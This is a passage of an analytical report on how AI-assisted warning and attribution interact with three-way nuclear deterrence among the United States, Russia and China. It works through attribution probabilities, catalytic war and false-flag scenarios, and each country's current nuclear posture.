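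The same geography would matter in a war between the United States and China. The shortest path from the American silo fields to Beijing crosses eastern Siberia, so Russian officers would have minutes to judge whether the warheads were headed for Russia or China. Submarines in the Pacific could fire from other directions.

AI would probably reduce this danger slightly. Ordinary software can already work out where a warhead will land, but AI could help link the American rockets to a launch elsewhere. The danger arises because the rockets' flight path crosses a third country.

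### How a second suspect changes the odds

Suppose an American warning satellite fails during a crisis. Before examining the data, analysts estimate a 50 per cent chance that Russia disabled it, a 30 per cent chance that China did, and a 20 per cent chance that it malfunctioned. They then run AI software that compares the satellite's last signals with those from earlier incidents, and the software identifies Russia as the cause. The table uses invented error rates to show what would happen in 100 such failures.

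| True cause | Failures | Chance of the verdict "Russia" | "Russia" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| China | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Malfunction | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Thirteen of the 53 "Russia" verdicts are wrong, or about 25 per cent. If China is not a suspect and the other odds keep their proportions, Russia causes about 71 of every 100 failures, and malfunctions cause the other 29. The software's ability to recognise a Russian attack has not changed, but only about six of its roughly 63 "Russia" verdicts are now wrong, or 9 per cent.

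The software still helps. Without it, analysts who always blamed Russia would be wrong 50 per cent of the time when there are two suspects and 29 per cent of the time when Russia is the only one. But the software may also make a government confident enough to retaliate.

If the United States retaliated against Russia only when it was at least 75 per cent sure, it would never act on the original odds. With the software, it would wrongly retaliate against Russia after 13 in 100 failures if China were also a suspect, and after about six in 100 if China were not. The difference of about seven in 100 is a joint effect of AI and the third power.

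If the United States instead had to be 80 per cent sure before retaliating, the result would reverse, and a second suspect could prevent a mistaken retaliation. After the verdict, it would be only 75.5 per cent sure if China were also a suspect, so it would not retaliate at all. If Russia were the only suspect, it would be 91 per cent sure, so it would retaliate and still make six mistakes.

If a second, independent program with the same error rates also identified Russia as the attacker, the chance of error would fall from 25 to about 10 per cent. It would stay at 25 per cent if the two programs always made the same mistakes.

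Waiting for more certainty is also risky. At the 80 per cent standard, Russia could disable 50 satellites without a response, and it might disable more once it realised this.

### A model of deterrence when blame is uncertain

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a model of how attackers respond to uncertain blame. They had cyberattacks in mind. The model has one defender and any number of possible attackers, and works as follows:

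1. Chance gives one attacker an opportunity, or gives nobody one.
2. An attacker with an opportunity decides whether to attack.
3. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened.
4. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K if attacked and gains y from retaliating against the attacker. Retaliating against an innocent country gives it y − 1, which is always a loss because y is less than 1. K is larger than y, so the defender would rather prevent an attack than avenge it. Each country knows its own x or y but can only estimate the others'.

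These payoffs lead to two rules:

attack if x > chance of retaliation after attacking − chance of retaliation after not attacking

retaliate if y > 1 − chance that the suspect is guilty

A defender with a y of 0.25 therefore needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. It judges how likely a suspect is to be guilty by how well the evidence fits that suspect and how often each country attacks.

The defender can make three kinds of error: it can have a false alarm, miss a real attack or blame the wrong country. Baliga and colleagues give examples of each:

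- **False alarm:** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers working for the party's Michigan branch had staged it as a test.
- **Missed attack:** For more than a year, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
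- **Wrong culprit:** In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, it found hackers in its military networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The model's central finding is that when one country becomes more aggressive, the others can attack with less risk of retaliation. Suppose a certain pattern of evidence appears in 80 per cent of Chinese attacks and 30 per cent of Russian ones. If the two countries attack equally often, China is responsible for 73 per cent of the attacks that show the pattern. If Russia begins attacking twice as often, China's share falls to 57 per cent. A defender that needs to be 65 per cent sure will then stop retaliating against China, which can attack more freely.

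This does not spiral endlessly, because suspicion depends on how often the countries attack relative to each other. If China also doubled its attacks, the pattern would again point to China 73 per cent of the time. The model always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change on its own.

During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, hackers disrupted television and internet systems. The attack came from North Korean internet addresses, but American officials later blamed Russian military intelligence. North Korea was easy to frame because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky said that if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China, it would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

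### When better attribution backfires

Baliga and colleagues find that the effect of better attribution on deterrence depends on which errors the defender corrects, assuming that the attackers know about the change. Governments usually expect better attribution to strengthen deterrence.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and always identifies the culprit | Stronger | The guilty country faces more retaliation, and nobody else becomes a suspect |
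| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger | Each remaining alarm gives better grounds for retaliating |
| It detects more attacks of every kind and identifies culprits as well as before | Stronger | A given alarm is less likely to be false |
| It stops detecting attacks that it could not trace well enough to punish | Stronger | Those attacks no longer confuse the evidence against other countries |
| It detects more attacks that are especially hard to trace | Can be weaker | The new cases confuse evidence that used to point to one country |
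| It gets conclusive proof in some cases where it would have retaliated anyway | Can be weaker | Cases without the proof begin to look like false alarms |

In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia may each attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest all produce signal 1. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, produce signal 1 or produce signal 2. At first, Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Signal 1 then comes from an Israeli attack 76 per cent of the time and signal 2 always comes from a Saudi one, so Iran retaliates after both.

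Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now produce signal 2. That signal no longer proves Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia begins attacking at every opportunity. With more Saudi attacks, Israel is behind signal 1 only about 62 per cent of the time. Iran stops retaliating after that signal too, and Israel also begins attacking at every opportunity.

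Conclusive proof can backfire even with only one attacker. In another example, the United States discovers that a quarter of North Korea's attacks contain a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When a suspicious event lacks the snippet, the United States now thinks a false alarm is more likely, so it retaliates a third of the time instead of two-thirds. North Korea then attacks at 33 per cent of its opportunities, up from 25 per cent.

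A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate after the clearest evidence. In the paper's example, this commitment cuts attacks from 100 to 25 per cent of the attacker's opportunities. The defender retaliates 75 per cent of the time after the clearest signal, up from 50 per cent. It stops retaliating after a vaguer signal, because with so few attacks, most of those signals are false alarms.

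This matters for STRATCOM's plan to use AI to detect intruders in its networks. The software would strengthen deterrence if it also identified the intruders, or if it detected more intrusions of every kind without making the intruders harder to identify. If it mostly found intrusions that could be either Russian or Chinese, the United States might become less willing to punish either country.

### From computer networks to nuclear war

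The model fits attacks on satellites and command networks fairly well, because several countries can carry out such attacks, the evidence is often unclear, and the victim can respond in a limited way. It fits nuclear retaliation much less well.

A nuclear strike on an innocent nuclear power could bring a nuclear strike in return. If the harm from that mistake is 100 times the defender's gain from punishing the right country, y is 0.01 and the defender must be more than 99 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. The model then implies that a nuclear attack of unknown origin would often go unpunished. But an attacker would also have far more to lose. If its gain from attacking is a hundredth of the damage it would suffer from retaliation, raising the chance of retaliation by just over one percentage point is enough to deter it.

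In the model, a country that the defender attacks by mistake cannot retaliate, so the game ends there. Baliga and colleagues suggest that in a fuller version, confusion about who attacked might sometimes contain a war. If the United States wrongly attacked Russia and Russia could not tell who had done it, Russia might not respond, and the error would act as a "firewall". This is plausible for a cyberattack, but Russia would be able to tell that missiles launched from American silos came from the United States.

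In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options also always strengthens deterrence, while adding a weaker one can undermine it by tempting the defender to use it instead. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the Trump administration's 2018 policy of allowing nuclear retaliation for devastating cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the possible consequences of making nuclear first use seem normal. It also leaves out the wider war that might follow.

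Finally, the model assumes that the defender knows how often its evidence is wrong. Suppose American officials believe that the satellite software would attribute only 5 per cent of Chinese attacks to Russia, when the true figure is 30 per cent. They would think a "Russia" verdict was 88 per cent likely to be right, when the true likelihood was 75 per cent. Under the 80 per cent standard, they would retaliate when they should have held back. They could easily make this mistake because few countries have attacked warning satellites, so developers would have little real data for testing.

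### Catalytic war

In the cases so far, the attacker may want to stay hidden but does not necessarily want anyone else to fight. A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two other powers, deliberately or not. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it.

During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kahn warned in 1962 that the spread of nuclear weapons would let many countries do this. He also noticed that a country could attack more safely when another country was the obvious suspect, an effect Baliga and colleagues later found in their model. He expected large powers to stage incidents too, perhaps by faking a small country's missile launch to justify disarming it.

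The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov raised this danger at the arms talks in April 1970. According to a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, he wanted measures against war through "provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was limiting where missile submarines could patrol. He may have had China in mind, given the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969.

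No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and many analysts thought the idea unworkable. The political scientist James Johnson argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that AI and cyber operations make such a war more plausible, because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start one and could instead attack the information that leaders rely on.

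Johnson describes three scenarios in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*:

- A group hacks two nuclear powers and makes each think the other did it. One of them, expecting an attack, strikes first.
- Someone floods social media with fake satellite images of one country's mobile missile launchers on the move. Its rival cannot check them in time and launches what it thinks is a pre-emptive strike.
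- A government hires hackers to make a deepfake, a realistic AI forgery, of a rival's commanders planning an attack. The hackers feed it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of the supposed target.

He also gives a real example from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and the matter ended there.

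The case shows that a senior official can believe a crude forgery, but the minister only wrote a post. In all three scenarios, a government launches an attack because it believes false evidence, and Johnson offers little evidence that such a belief would lead to an attack. He accepts that software might expose a forgery or that the two governments might clear it up in private. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which also discusses false-flag cyber operations, describes the debate as largely "theoretical and speculative".

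### False flags with three powers

In a false-flag operation, an attacker poses as someone else. This doesn't require AI, as the borrowed North Korean addresses at the Olympics show. AI could make imitation easier and more convincing by copying another group's code or writing in its language. It could also help investigators notice the imitators' mistakes.

In the satellite example, suppose China learns to imitate Russia so well that the software attributes 80 per cent of Chinese attacks to Russia, the same share as for Russian attacks. In 100 failures, it would then attribute 68 to Russia, and 28 of those 68 attributions, or 41 per cent, would be wrong. A second program would help little if the same imitation caused the same error in both.

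Baliga and colleagues also concluded that, other things being equal, an attacker would imitate the country that is most aggressive, easiest to imitate, and easiest to detect and identify. Evidence that points to such a country is especially convincing, so the imitator draws less suspicion. Training software to recognise Russian operations could therefore give China more reason to imitate Russia.

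With only two major powers, anyone trying to set them against each other has to be an outsider, such as a smaller country or a terrorist group. With three, one major power could try to set the other two against each other, and it would have far better hackers and satellites than most outsiders. A third power also raises the number of possible false accusations an instigator could encourage from two to six, because each country could wrongly blame either of the other two.

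A major power would also have much more to lose than a terrorist group if its rivals discovered the plot. Suppose it values a war between them at 20 and would suffer a loss of 100 if they exposed it. If the plot has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the expected gain is only 1, so the plot isn't worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 1 per cent. Even success might be worth little, since the war could harm the plotter too. A power that only wants to spy or disable a satellite may still use a false flag, and could start a war by accident.

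### Would a leader wait for certainty?

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, makes the main argument against these scenarios. He writes that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. A leader with a secure second-strike force can take a few minutes to check for an accident or a third party's mischief, and a rival who knows this has less reason to rush.

The argument for waiting to identify the attacker is strongest when the attack is small. The Lowy Institute's commentary on *A House of Dynamite* objects that a single missile would not put the president on a deadline, because American submarines would survive whatever happened. Over the following hours, days or weeks, the United States would almost certainly learn who fired the missile, and could retaliate then.

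A country can decide whether to wait by comparing the harm that delay would do with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that hitting the wrong country would do 100 units of harm, and that a week's investigation would reduce the chance of doing so from 25 to 5 per cent. Waiting lowers the expected harm of a mistake from 25 units to 5, so it is worthwhile unless the delay itself does more than 20 units of harm. For a country whose submarines are safe at sea, a week's delay after a single missile would do very little harm.

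Delay could do much more harm if a warning satellite failed in a severe crisis. A country that relied on launch on warning would lose some of its ability to see an attack coming, and might fear that its silo missiles would be next. An intrusion into its command network could make it fear losing the ability to send orders. Russia and China have more reason than the United States to worry about this, because a larger share of their retaliatory power is on land.

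Even with more time, investigators may not identify the attacker. American officials blamed Russia for the Olympics attack about two weeks after the opening ceremony, but Stuxnet went unrecognised for more than a year. A leader might also face public pressure to act before the investigation ends.

The 1998 intrusions show that a country can act on a mistaken attribution before anyone corrects it, since the United States sent its strike team while it still suspected Iraq. No country's nuclear forces were at risk, so the investigators had time to keep looking for the attacker.

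Leaders who wait to retaliate may still take precautions immediately. If a satellite failed and both Russia and China were suspects, the United States might disperse its bombers and send more submarines to sea. At least one innocent country would see American forces preparing for war and not know why. Schelling suggested that after a possible accident or third-party mischief, the United States and the Soviet Union could reassure each other and ask each other to wait until the facts were clear. With two suspects, the United States would have to contact both, and one might have disabled the satellite.

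## What are the three countries arguing about in their nuclear postures now?

A country's nuclear posture is its mix of weapons, alert levels, targets and stated reasons for firing. It largely determines whether a leader can wait for better evidence or must act on a warning. The United States, China and Russia are all changing their postures, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many long-range nuclear weapons any of them may deploy.

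### Warheads and the end of New START

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) give the most widely used public estimates of the three arsenals. The figure for deployed Chinese warheads comes from *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The figure for deployed American warheads comes from treaty data that Luchina cites.

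| Country | Warheads available to the military | Deployed on long-range forces |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,700 (February 2026) | 1,419 (treaty count, March 2023) |
| Russia | About 4,400 (March 2026) | About 1,796 (March 2026) |
| China | About 620 (July 2026) | Perhaps up to 34 (January 2026) |

The deployed figures are not directly comparable. The Russian estimate includes about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted one warhead per bomber. Russia also has about 1,794 shorter-range warheads, which no treaty has limited.

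New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia has said it will keep to these limits as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to them for a year, but the Trump administration turned him down, and an administration official called the treaty a "bad deal".

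*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. By December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Washington and Moscow blame each other for the end of New START. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, ambassador Gennady Gatilov says the treaty lapsed because Washington was ready to use its spare capacity to deploy more weapons. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wants a new agreement that includes China. A paper from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as the main obstacles to an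 extension. On that account, China's build-up helped to end a treaty between the United States and Russia, and AI played no part.

If Russia abandoned the limits, it could increase its deployed warheads by as much as 60 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that arming the bombers would take hours or days, loading the submarines months, and changing the land-based missiles several years. Other countries would probably notice the increase but would find it harder to measure. Russia last shared treaty data in September 2022. The treaty's inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. Satellite images of a closed silo don't show this, so image-recognition software can count silos faster but can't replace the inspections.

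On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

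China objects to a three-way treaty mainly because its arsenal is much smaller, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia. The Arms Control Association wants the five long-established nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces, but a freeze would preserve those ratios.

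### Can one American arsenal deter two rivals?

In October 2023, Congress's bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission concluded that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its existing modernisation plans were not enough. It recommended preparing to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and buying more bombers and missile submarines than planned. Supporters of a build-up argue that the United States might have to fight both rivals, together or one after the other. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that opponents argue Russia and China would build more weapons in response.

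Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had taken the opposite view from the commission four months earlier. He said the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. But the administration left open whether the deployed force should grow.

In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter blamed the demand for more warheads on how the United States chooses its targets. American planners want to be able to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they are fired, an aim they call damage limitation, so each new Chinese missile becomes a new American target. The three authors argued that the United States should drop that aim and threaten other targets instead.

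Targeting China's new silos would take 700 warheads, or 45 per cent of the 1,550 that New START allowed, so choosing whether to target them greatly affects how many warheads a planner needs.

If the goal is only to deter a nuclear attack, the present American force looks sufficient, because Chinese silos don't make American submarines easier to find. The commission's argument is stronger if a president also wants to limit the damage from one rival and keep enough weapons to do the same against the other. But that goal may be unachievable, since a few surviving Russian or Chinese warheads could destroy several American cities.

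Congress has begun to prepare for a larger nuclear force. It has paid to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, and has told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman III land-based missiles.

Adding warheads to silo missiles would make the missiles more tempting targets. A president would then lose more by waiting, and would have more reason to act within minutes on a warning from software. Adding warheads to submarines would not create that pressure. Giving up damage limitation would reduce the pressure to act quickly for all three countries. The United States would have less need for AI that tracks mobile launchers, and Russia and China would have less reason to fire before losing their launchers.

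### Colby's limited nuclear options

At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium on 5 August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, described a different answer to the two-rival problem. He said a review of nuclear strategy would look for "rationally employable, limited options". Liang takes this to mean more tactical nuclear weapons.

Colby was less worried about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional conventional war in which someone used a few nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) describes the theory that an American president with only large weapons would have to choose between doing nothing and an overwhelming response. Colby had said in May, in *The Logic of America’s Defense Strategy* (2026), that an opponent fighting near its own territory might care more about the outcome than Americans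 did. Such an opponent might therefore doubt that a president would choose the overwhelming response.

Colby also said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. He came close to accepting that each can devastate the other whatever the other does, which American governments have traditionally refused to tell China. NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the administration was putting off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once.

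Critics think smaller weapons would make nuclear war more likely. In a letter of 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon to drop the plans because leaders might see such weapons as more usable (Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). Admiral Correll, the STRATCOM commander, argues by contrast that having more kinds of launcher in a region would make opponents more reluctant to use nuclear weapons there. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so there is no direct evidence for either view. The critics' argument has the advantage of not requiring both governments to agree, during a war, on where to stop.

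Limited options would also change who relies on AI, because regional commanders and their staffs would be watching for small attacks. A ballistic missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away arrives in less than ten minutes, and software might draft many small responses in that time. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure could receive AI-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions, which might include not firing.

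Correll said a variety of launchers would create "ambiguity" about what was in the region. That would make an opponent's warning of an attack harder to interpret. Suppose the United States has 400 cruise missiles of one type in the Pacific, and 20 carry nuclear warheads. A Chinese officer who saw ten approaching, and knew nothing else, would calculate a 40 per cent chance that at least one was nuclear (1 − 0.95^10). If the missile had no nuclear version, the chance would be zero. In practice the officer would also know that the United States would be unlikely to mix nuclear missiles into a salvo at random, but better tracking software could not show which type of warhead a missile carried.

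American officers have the same problem with China's DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Kristensen and Korda report that China added more DF-26 launchers in 2025. The danger exists between any two countries with such weapons.

### Golden Dome

President Trump announced Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, in January 2025 and put its cost at $175 billion that May. The Congressional Budget Office had just estimated that space-based interceptors alone might cost up to $542 billion over 20 years.

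China and Russia both object to the US Golden Dome missile shield. After a summit in May 2026, they jointly called it "a clear threat to strategic stability", Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. Each fears that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop a weakened retaliation. Russia's leaders have long held this fear, and Kristensen and colleagues think it partly explains Russia's modernisation.

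The shield would need automation whatever its effect on arsenal size. Interceptors in space would try to hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engine burns. If detection took one minute and the interceptor's flight took two, people would have zero to two minutes to decide whether to fire. The United States would probably have to let software fire the interceptors or let officers authorise firing in advance.

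A false alarm would then waste some interceptors instead of starting a nuclear war. But Russian and Chinese satellites might detect dozens of rockets firing in orbit with no missile launch to explain them, and both governments would simultaneously have to work out what was happening.

Golden Dome could also change how long leaders wait before deciding to launch. An American president who trusted the shield might feel able to wait, while Chinese and Russian leaders might feel they had to fire on warning. A full-sized launch would be more likely to get through the shield than the missiles that survived an attack.

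### Does one build-up cause another?

Opponents of an American build-up assume that rivals will match it. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who served on the 2023 commission, doubts this. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), he argues that American nuclear superiority does not necessarily provoke rivals to build more weapons, because governments also size their forces according to their own aims, money and technology.

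The long record gives him some support. The American stockpile fell from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 today. Contrary to what a simple rule of action and reaction would predict, China did not try to match the American stockpile when it was larger, and the United States has kept its reduced stockpile while China has expanded.

The rule works better for particular threats. When Putin presented new weapons in 2018, including the Sarmat missile and the Poseidon drone, he said they were a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. He had a political interest in blaming Washington, but the weapons were designed to get around missile defences, and Russia would have had little reason to build them if there were none. Such reactions can take more than a decade, so comparing arsenals year by year would miss them.

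American progress in tracking mobile launchers might have little effect on the number of Chinese missiles if Kroenig is right. But if governments react to specific threats, China would probably respond to better tracking software with more missiles, better decoys or a faster launch procedure.

### Why is China building more weapons?

According to Kristensen and Korda, China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but far fewer warheads to put on them. SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads rose only from 600 to 620 during 2025. China would have to add about 95 a year to reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon forecasts by the start of 2030.

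American forecasts of China's arsenal have often been wrong. In 1984 a US intelligence agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it forecast over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the current official figure of more than 600 unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They note that the Pentagon has stopped repeating its forecast of 1,500 by 2035, a total that would require China to produce more nuclear material.

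Others think these estimates are too low. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites Hui Zhang's history of China's weapons programme as evidence that the Federation of American Scientists has considerably understated China's nuclear progress. That evidence is mainly about how advanced Chinese warhead designs were by the 1990s. Smaller warheads would let each missile carry more, but the designs do not show how many warheads China has built.

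There are four main explanations for the build-up:

- **Survival.** China may fear that American missiles, precise conventional weapons and defences could together remove its ability to retaliate. Luchina describes the traditional Chinese approach as "first-strike uncertainty": an attacker could never be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. A larger force would replace that doubt with near certainty.
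- **Taiwan.** A stronger nuclear force might discourage the United States from fighting for Taiwan, even if China never intended to fire first.
- **Parity.** Some American officials have said that China wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will produce parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.
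- **Status.** Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Xi Jinping and those around him expect a larger arsenal to make the United States accept China's rise. On this view no exact number of warheads follows from a military plan.

China's government says it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", as quoted in The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. It has barely acknowledged the new silos. The desire for a force that could survive an attack best explains the pattern of construction, because an attacker would have to counter silos, mobile missiles and submarines in different ways. The Taiwan explanation may also be right, since such a force would help China in a crisis there.

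### Would China fire on warning?

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2015 defence white paper also called for better early warning and faster reaction. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, argued that China could launch its missiles once it had confirmed an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed, without breaking its promise. The textbook is not government policy, but it shows that Chinese officers had considered launch on warning well before work began on the new silo fields.

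The Pentagon believes those silos are meant for launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda agree that China is developing such a posture, but say its early-warning system is still in development. China also keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not retaliate with those warheads within minutes. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi seems unlikely to give the missile force warheads in normal times, because he has purged its leaders. China therefore appears to be building the option without yet being able to use it on a large scale.

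Submarines could make the option less necessary. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test at the missile's full range. Perry World House counts it as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after tests in the 1980s and 2024. From waters near China, a JL-2 could reach Hawaii and Alaska but not the rest of the United States.

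The test may have been a demonstration to Washington or a check of an ageing weapon. The Pentagon thinks China has already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3, so the launch is weak evidence of what those submarines can do now. But it shows that a warning system has to recognise peaceful launches from moving submarines as well as from known test sites.

If China adopted launch on warning, Xi would have to decide during an alert whether to fire before the incoming missiles landed, a decision no Chinese leader has had to make. If the alert reached the command centre in four minutes and crews needed five to fire, he would have about 21 minutes to decide if the missile came from an American silo and six if it came from a nearby submarine. The five minutes for launching is the American figure, and China might take longer.

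China would most likely aim a retaliatory strike at the United States. But if satellites missed the launch of a missile coming over Siberia, Chinese radar might not show which country had fired it, so software would have to identify the attacker as well as detect the attack.

Launch on warning would also make China's no-first-use pledge depend on sensors. If China launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

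### Russia's five conditions

President Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It lists five situations in which Russia could use nuclear weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues set out:

1. Russia has reliable data that someone has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies.
2. An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces abroad.
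3. An enemy disables important state or military sites, and this would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
4. A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
5. Russia has reliable data that a massive force of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and is crossing its border.

The first condition, the launch-on-warning option, was already in the 2020 doctrine. It refers to ballistic missiles of any kind, so Russia does not have to establish that they are nuclear. The fourth condition is looser than the 2020 version, which required a threat to the state's existence. The fifth is new.

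The list permits Russia to use nuclear weapons but does not require it to. Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones across the Russian border since the doctrine took effect, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans. Much of the wording may be meant to frighten Western governments out of helping Ukraine.

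The words "reliable data" still matter for AI because someone has to decide what counts as reliable, and if software attached a confidence score to its warnings, that score could come to determine the answer. The fifth condition would be especially hard to automate. A program would have to distinguish a large conventional raid from the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces, even though the drones and cruise missiles look much the same in both.

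Russia keeps its long-range missiles ready to launch within minutes. Putin is thought to need either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff to sign a launch order. That would add a second person to the decision, which the American system does not require, but that person would probably rely on the same warning data as Putin.

### The state of Russian warning

Russia's radars seem to be in better condition than its satellites. It lost several Soviet radar sites when the Soviet Union broke up and has since built a new network, Voronezh. For about a year from late 2014, it had no working warning satellites. It launched six new Tundra satellites between 2015 and 2022. Outside observers doubt that all of them still work, and the Russian government does not say whether they do.

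Radars give less warning than satellites. A radar with a range of 6,000 kilometres would detect a warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second about 14 minutes before impact, while a satellite could report the launch nearly 30 minutes before impact. With too few satellites, Russian leaders could lose about half their warning time and the independent check that a second kind of sensor provides. AI could help extract more information from the radar data, but it could not restore the lost time.

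The war in Ukraine has put the radars at risk too. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked warning radars at Armavir and near Orsk, damaging at least the one at Armavir. Both radars face mainly south, away from the American silo fields. Under the third condition, Russia could treat the loss of a warning radar as an attack on its ability to respond, although it did not do so in 2024.

Russia's early-warning problem comes mostly from the United States and its allies. Putin would have 14 to 30 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack, minus the time his staff and launch crews needed, and less if the missiles came from a nearby submarine. Faulty or sparse warning satellites would make the problem worse even if China had no nuclear weapons.

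### Do Russia and China act together?

American worry about China and Russia is greatest if the two would act together. Luchina, a Russian analyst, calls the present arrangement a "stable marriage", the political scientist Lowell Dittmer's term for a triangle in which two countries cooperate against the third. Luchina expects any strengthening of American forces to push China and Russia closer together, and thinks this arms race will be harder to stop than the one during the Cold War.

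There is plenty of evidence that China and Russia are politically aligned. In May 2025, Xi and Putin issued a statement on global strategic stability that accused the United States of raising the risk of nuclear war, and they promised to address threats jointly, as Liu reported in the South China Morning Post. A year later they condemned Washington's "irresponsible" nuclear policy, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US* (2026). This was only a week after Xi had received Trump in Beijing.

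Russia and China also cooperate in practice. They have had an agreement to notify each other of missile launches since 2009, and their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019. Russia has also helped China with missile warning, but the fuel that the Russian company Rosatom supplied for China's new fast-breeder reactors may matter more to the size of China's arsenal. China says the reactors are for civilian use, while the Pentagon believes they could also produce plutonium for warheads.

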